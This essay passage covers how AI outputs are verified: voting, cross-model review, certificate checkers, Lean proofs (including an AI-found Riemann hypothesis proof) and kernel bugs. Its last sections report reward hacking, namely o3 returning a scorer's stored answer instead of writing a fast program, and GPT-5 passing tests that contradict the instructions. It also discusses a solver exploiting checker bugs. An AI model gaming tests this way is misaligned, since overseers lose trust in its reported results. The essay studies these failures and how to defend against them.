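### A different method

Jin and colleagues used a disagreement to design a narrower check. Their method, MirageCheck, uses the same model throughout but gives each stage only part of the information:

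1. The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer.
2. It turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might be which side the shadow is on.
3. In a new context, the model answers that question without seeing either of the earlier answers.
4. The model then decides which answer the recorded observation supports. The system withdraws its acceptance unless this is the original answer.

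In an early test of this idea, asking the narrow question caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the verifier had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. The full method lowered the average false acceptance rate by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that judged without relying on the original answer, though it still requires the model to see the shadow correctly.

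A second method can't catch a wrong assumption that it shares with the first. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models tested programs they had written for engineering simulations. In 71 of the failures studied (28.5%), the program and the reference calculation used to check it shared an untested assumption or error. If a model uses the same wrong formula in both, the results will agree even though both are wrong.

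### Another model

Song's experiment gives some support for using a different model. One review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gain may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The experiment also tested only planted errors, not natural ones.

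In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) studied natural mistakes by repeating a well-known experiment from 1986. In the original, 27 people separately wrote versions of the same missile-defence program, and these versions failed on the same inputs more often than independent errors would explain. The new experiment used coding agents with models from several companies, writing in three programming languages. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed an initial test on a million random inputs each.

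Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many programs from different companies made the same geometry mistake. To test whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. That circle isn't always the smallest one that contains the points, and it can be enormous if they are almost in a line.

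Combining programs was still useful. The researchers tried every possible group of three and took a majority vote, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group failed on 419. A vote can overrule a mistake only when just one of the three programs makes it.

### A million steps by vote

Voting can help much more when errors are occasional slips. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used it to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Over that many moves, a model that gets each one right 99.9% of the time has practically no chance of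 finishing without a mistake.

The researchers' system, MAKER, handles each move separately:

1. It gives a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the new position.
2. A program discards the response if it is too long or in the wrong format.
3. The system repeats this until one answer has three more votes than any other, and then goes on to the next move.

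If the model gives the right answer with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the right answer is the first to lead by *k* votes with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>).

With 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so a run of a million moves has about a 99.9% chance of being perfect. With a lead of two, the chance falls to about 35%. A lead of four would make a billion-move run about as reliable as a million-move run with a lead of three. In the actual run, MAKER completed every move correctly.

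This success depended on several conditions. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step was small and had one right answer, which let a program count identical responses. The right answer also had to be more likely than any particular wrong one.

The errors also had to be nearly independent. Before the full run, the researchers tested the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. Li and Hai's result was very different, although both experiments ran a single model repeatedly. The tasks probably explain the difference. A model is likely to judge a common misconception the same way each time, but GPT-4.1 mini could move the disks correctly and made only occasional mistakes.

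Discarding long or badly formatted responses helped keep the errors independent. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong far more often, usually because the reasoning had become confused and circular. Without this filtering, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce.

Many tasks don't come with a strategy or an obvious way to divide them into steps. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini decide how to break up multiplication problems, and used voting to choose both the breakdowns and the answers. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit multiplication right and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is promising, but multiplication is unusually easy to break into steps.

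Even in the puzzle, some errors were not independent. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other move. In the published incorrect responses, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2. The correct answer eventually won, but if this misreading had been more common than the correct reading, the wrong move would probably have won.

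## What is gained when a fixed program does the checking?

In the Towers of Hanoi run, a program that applied the puzzle's rules could have rejected any attempt to move a disk with another on top of it, no matter how many votes the move received. Such a program has no trained parameters, so it can't share the solver's misreadings.

In the usual design, a learned solver proposes an answer with a certificate, and a checker program tests the certificate to accept or reject the answer. After a rejection, the solver can try again or the system can decline to answer.

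Suppose a network answers that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and adds the certificate 53 = 212 − 159. The program confirms that 53 divides both numbers (4 × 53 = 212 and 3 × 53 = 159) and that the subtraction is right. Any common divisor of the two numbers must also divide their difference, so none is larger than 53. The program also accepts a lucky guess with a valid certificate, and it should, because the answer is still correct.

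### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a network that works this way a *Self-Proving model*. They trained a very small transformer, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. One version learned only to give answers. The others also learned to prove them to a simple checker program, by one of three methods:

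- In *Transcript Learning*, the model imitates records of exchanges in which the checker accepted a correct answer. An ordinary program can produce these records.
- In *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback*, the model writes its own proofs, and training moves it towards the ones that the checker accepts. This works only if some of its proofs already pass, so the researchers used it after Transcript Learning.
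- In *Annotated Transcript Learning*, the records also include intermediate steps of the working.

The table converts their percentages into results for 1,000 typical pairs of numbers.

| Training | Right and proved | Right but not proved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0 | 998 | 2 |
| Transcript Learning | 603 | 385 | 12 |
| Transcript Learning, then reinforcement learning | 783 | 206 | 11 |
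| Annotated Transcript Learning | 960 | 26 | 14 |

The model that gave only answers was right most often (99.8% of inputs), but its users can't tell which two answers in 1,000 are wrong. The annotated model was right on 98.6% of inputs and proved its answer on 96.0%, so out of 1,000 answers, its users can rely completely on 960 and must handle the other 40 some other way. The annotated model makes more mistakes, but its result is better if one wrong answer would be a disaster.

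The intermediate steps made the largest difference, probably because finding the numbers for a certificate usually takes several calculations that depend on each other, and a network does these more easily when it writes them out.

Nobody needs a neural network for this task, since Euclid's algorithm always gives the right answer. The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce certificates. The design is more useful for problems where no reliable program can find the answer but a program can still check a proposed answer.

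### Every input and the average input

Paradise (2026), in the lecture *Self-Proving Models*, distinguishes two reasons to trust a model. One is that it does well on average, which a test on sample questions can show. The other is that a particular answer is right, which doesn't follow from a good average.

Soundness gives the second kind of assurance. Amit and colleagues require that, for every input and every wrong answer, no solver can make the checker accept that answer with probability above a small limit *s*. This holds even for a solver with unlimited computing power that has read the checker's code. Researchers prove soundness by analysing the checker, before they train a model. For the common-divisor check, *s* is zero because the check is exact arithmetic.

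The proving rate depends on the model and on which inputs it receives. If a model proves a share *β* of its answers on typical inputs, at least a share *β* − *s* of its answers on those inputs must be right. But it may still fail to prove its answer to the next question.

The annotated model may fail to prove almost anything about 20-digit numbers, which it never saw in training, but a sound checker will still reject every wrong answer. This also makes the checker safe to train against, unlike the flawed verifiers that solvers learned to exploit.

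The theory of how models learn to prove is weaker than the theory of checking. Amit and colleagues prove that Transcript Learning can reach any chosen proving rate with enough examples. In their bound, the number of examples grows with the square of the proof's length and quadruples when the failure rate is halved. But the theorem assumes that the training objective has a single peak, an assumption that real networks generally don't satisfy, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem that the method works.

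Some claims have no known short certificate, such as the claim that no timetable satisfies a long list of rules. A checker can still test these by asking the solver randomly chosen questions over several rounds, because a solver defending a false claim will very probably contradict itself. Paradise cites a theorem that this is possible for any claim a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would take an enormous amount of time, but the method saves work only for the checker.

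### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The verifiers that DeepSeek and NVIDIA trained judged proofs written in ordinary language. *Lean*, a proof assistant, checks proofs written in a formal language, and the proof itself is the certificate. Lean's *kernel*, a small part of the program, checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A person, a language model or both can write the proof.

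The largest test of this arrangement so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Under the hypothesis, every zero except the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on has a real part of ½.

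The proof consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, two of these files contain the whole claim. One defines four statements, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The other proves these statements and the Riemann hypothesis itself by citing theorems from the remaining files.

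*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest puts an upper limit on certain sums over the primes. The second shows that a zero to the right of the line at ½ would contradict this limit. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs any zero on the left with one on the right, to conclude that zeros can lie only on the line.

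The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. The files compile, meaning that Lean can process them all without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this and obtained the same exported proof.
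3. The theorem that the files prove is exactly that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and Mathlib, and two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem.
4. Every step is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted the exported proof.

The third check is needed because a long file can redefine a familiar name, so a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" might be a different statement. The fourth check used an exported copy containing only the proof steps, so no hidden code in the original files could run and affect the result.

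Individual mathematicians published their own checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files, passing each one through Lean's kernel again, and running a second checker, nanoda, on the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results depend on. None of these checks found an error. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda checked the exported proof, which takes up about 62 gigabytes, in 28 minutes on a large computer, and that the fastest checker took just over three minutes.

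Sutherland's page also records that two of the checkers supplied with Lean failed to give a verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of one of them supported it and accepted the proof. A checker that stops when it reaches something it doesn't support is much safer than one that gives a verdict anyway.

### What people still had to read

To accept the result, people had to read the statement, the definitions it depends on and the axioms, but not the 17 million lines.

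Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes up only a line or two. In words, if *s* is a complex number at which the zeta function is zero, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Someone has to notice that Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so *n* + 1 is right and the excluded zeros start at −2. Someone also has to know that the zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one and the statement excludes that point.

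Readers also have to trust Mathlib's definitions of the zeta function and the complex numbers. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

An *axiom* is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Authors can add their own, so a one-line "proof" of the Riemann hypothesis would compile if its author had added the hypothesis as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and both Rubinstein and Sutherland found only the three standard ones. Under one of these, two statements are equal if each implies the other. Lean can't determine whether mathematicians should accept the three axioms, though they do.

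The checks don't explain the proof. Rubinstein also wrote a guide to it with help from three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from thirteen assumptions stated in classical language, none of which it proves outright. Mathematicians therefore knew the theorem was true before any of them had a complete, readable explanation of why.

Shorter versions may help. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran this version through six kernels, and all accepted it.

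### When the checker has a bug

A checker program can itself have bugs, as Lean's kernel has. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that came to light in July 2026. Ramana Kumar had published a supposed disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple sequence of numbers. The kernel accepted it because it failed to check part of the input in one unusual kind of definition. The same bug let people prove contradictions. Lean's developers fixed it within an hour of the formal report.

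The supposed disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent program written in a different language. The two programs had different bugs, and the file happened to exploit both. Nanoda's developers had fixed its bug a week before, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the file.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) takes this as a reason to doubt that separate checkers are worth the effort. He knew of no case where one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compared using them to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, because it took two distinct bugs to get a false proof through. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity then found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one. That seems to answer most of Paulson's objection, though these bugs were found by deliberate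 search and were not errors in proofs that people had relied on.

Lean's developers have since gone further by proving a checker correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, the checker that took three minutes on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent, under close supervision by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. This means con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction, as long as standard set theory is consistent.

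A learned system therefore helped write the program that checks learned systems. This is only partly circular, because con-leche is fixed, people can inspect it, and its proof is a certificate that another program, Lean's original kernel, has checked. A bug in that kernel could in theory have let through a false proof about con-leche. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same method. The two compilers are unlikely to have the same fault.

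### Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A flawless checker can still confirm the wrong theorem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a short example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The same statement written in Lean for all natural numbers looks right but is false, because 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>.

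A mistake that makes a statement false would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. It is worse if the mistake makes the statement weaker than intended, because a proof may then be easy to find, and every checker will accept it.

Buzzard also gives figures for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with Lean code. Of 290 results with such code, about 38 (13%) had code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

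Reading the statement can be a large task. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of algebra. Someone would have to check about 5,600 lines of definitions to know that the formal statement is right, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have done so carefully. The best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. This is fairly good evidence when the theorem gives a complete list, because a wrongly defined entry would probably make the theorem false, but it would be poor evidence for a theorem that a mistake could make trivial.

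A formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, follows a different argument from the paper it accompanies. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean counts as successful if the result compiles, so it can replace a faulty step with a sound one or change the whole argument. Lean then checks the new argument instead of the written one. If the formal statement expresses the theorem correctly, the theorem is still true, but the written proof may contain errors that nobody has found.

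They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics correctly, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. This rules out a perfect general translator, but experts can still agree on what a particular sentence means, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis.

### Tests for software

Most software comes without a proof, and its usual checker program is a set of tests, which cover only the inputs that somebody chose.

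In 2023 Jiawei Liu and colleagues measured how much this matters on HumanEval, a popular set of 164 small programming problems, by expanding its tests about 80-fold. GPT-4's programs passed the original tests on 88.4% of the problems but the expanded tests on only 76.2%, so about one in seven of the programs that had counted as correct were wrong. The researchers also found errors in 18 of the reference solutions used to determine the expected results. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such problems, but tests that aren't thorough can still miss them.

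An existing program can supply expected results for any number of inputs. In 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes porting the original's 535,000 or so lines in 11 days. In a port, the old program largely defines what the new one should do, so a checker can run both on the same input and compare the results.

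If two programs differ on one input in a million, comparing them on 1,000 random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference. Freivalds' check, by contrast, catches any wrong product at least half the time. Comparing a new program with an old one also treats the old program's bugs as correct, and can't check features the old program lacked.

According to Lean's website, Amazon Web Services uses both proof and testing to check Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved security properties of it. They also run the model and the production code on the same inputs to look for differences. The proofs cover every input to the model, but only the testing checks whether the code that customers use behaves like the model.

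### Code with a machine-checked proof

A proof about the production code itself removes that gap. The solver receives a *specification*, a formal statement of what the code must do, and has to write the code and a proof that it meets the specification for every input.

The most comprehensive figures come from a 2025 study in which Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models produced code with an accepted proof for 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus find much of the proof automatically, while in Lean the author usually has to write more of it. The problems also differed between languages, so the percentages don't reflect the languages alone.

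For VERINA, another test from 2025, Zhe Ye and colleagues had models write the code, the specification and the proof as separate tasks in Lean. The best model got well over half of the programs and about half of the specifications right, but found fewer than 5% of the proofs in one attempt.

Models have become much better at proofs since then. Con-leche is a complete, fast program with a machine-checked proof, and Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, begun in August 2026, contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. Both are single projects that took a lot of effort, so they show what is possible but not how often it would work for ordinary software.

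The result for specifications may stay relevant longer. When a model can't find a proof, the checker rejects its attempt and the failure is visible, but when the model writes a bad specification, the checker may accept a proof that a wrong program meets it. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and this is easy to prove. The checker can't detect that the specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

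### Passing the test without doing the task

A weak test becomes more dangerous when the solver searches for ways to pass it. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited the automatic scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) on a set of AI research programming tasks. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but instead it found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and stored in memory, and returned that.

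On a broader set of tasks, METR found this kind of cheating in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). In the research tasks, the model could see how the scoring worked, which probably explains much of the difference. A cheating rate, like a false acceptance rate, therefore depends on both the solver and the test.

These cases are hard to count because someone has to recognise each trick. ImpossibleBench, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids this problem by changing the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. Any program that passes must therefore have broken the instructions. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks. Both models are now old, and newer ones may cheat more or less often, but the method works for any model.

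The false disproof of Collatz shows what the same behaviour could look like in mathematics, where the solver would try to find a kernel bug instead of a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. A kernel also offers much less opportunity for this than most software tests, because it applies a short list of rules that many people have examined, while a typical test suite samples a few cases of a task that nobody has fully specified.

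Developers can make cheating harder by preventing a model from editing or reading the tests used to check its code. The model then can't delete tests it fails or write code that recognises only the tested inputs. But hiding the tests also deprives a model that isn't cheating of information it could use to find its mistakes. Lean largely avoids this trade-off because only a valid proof can pass a sound checker. Developers can therefore let the model read the statement, the rules and even the kernel's source code, and run the checker any number of times.
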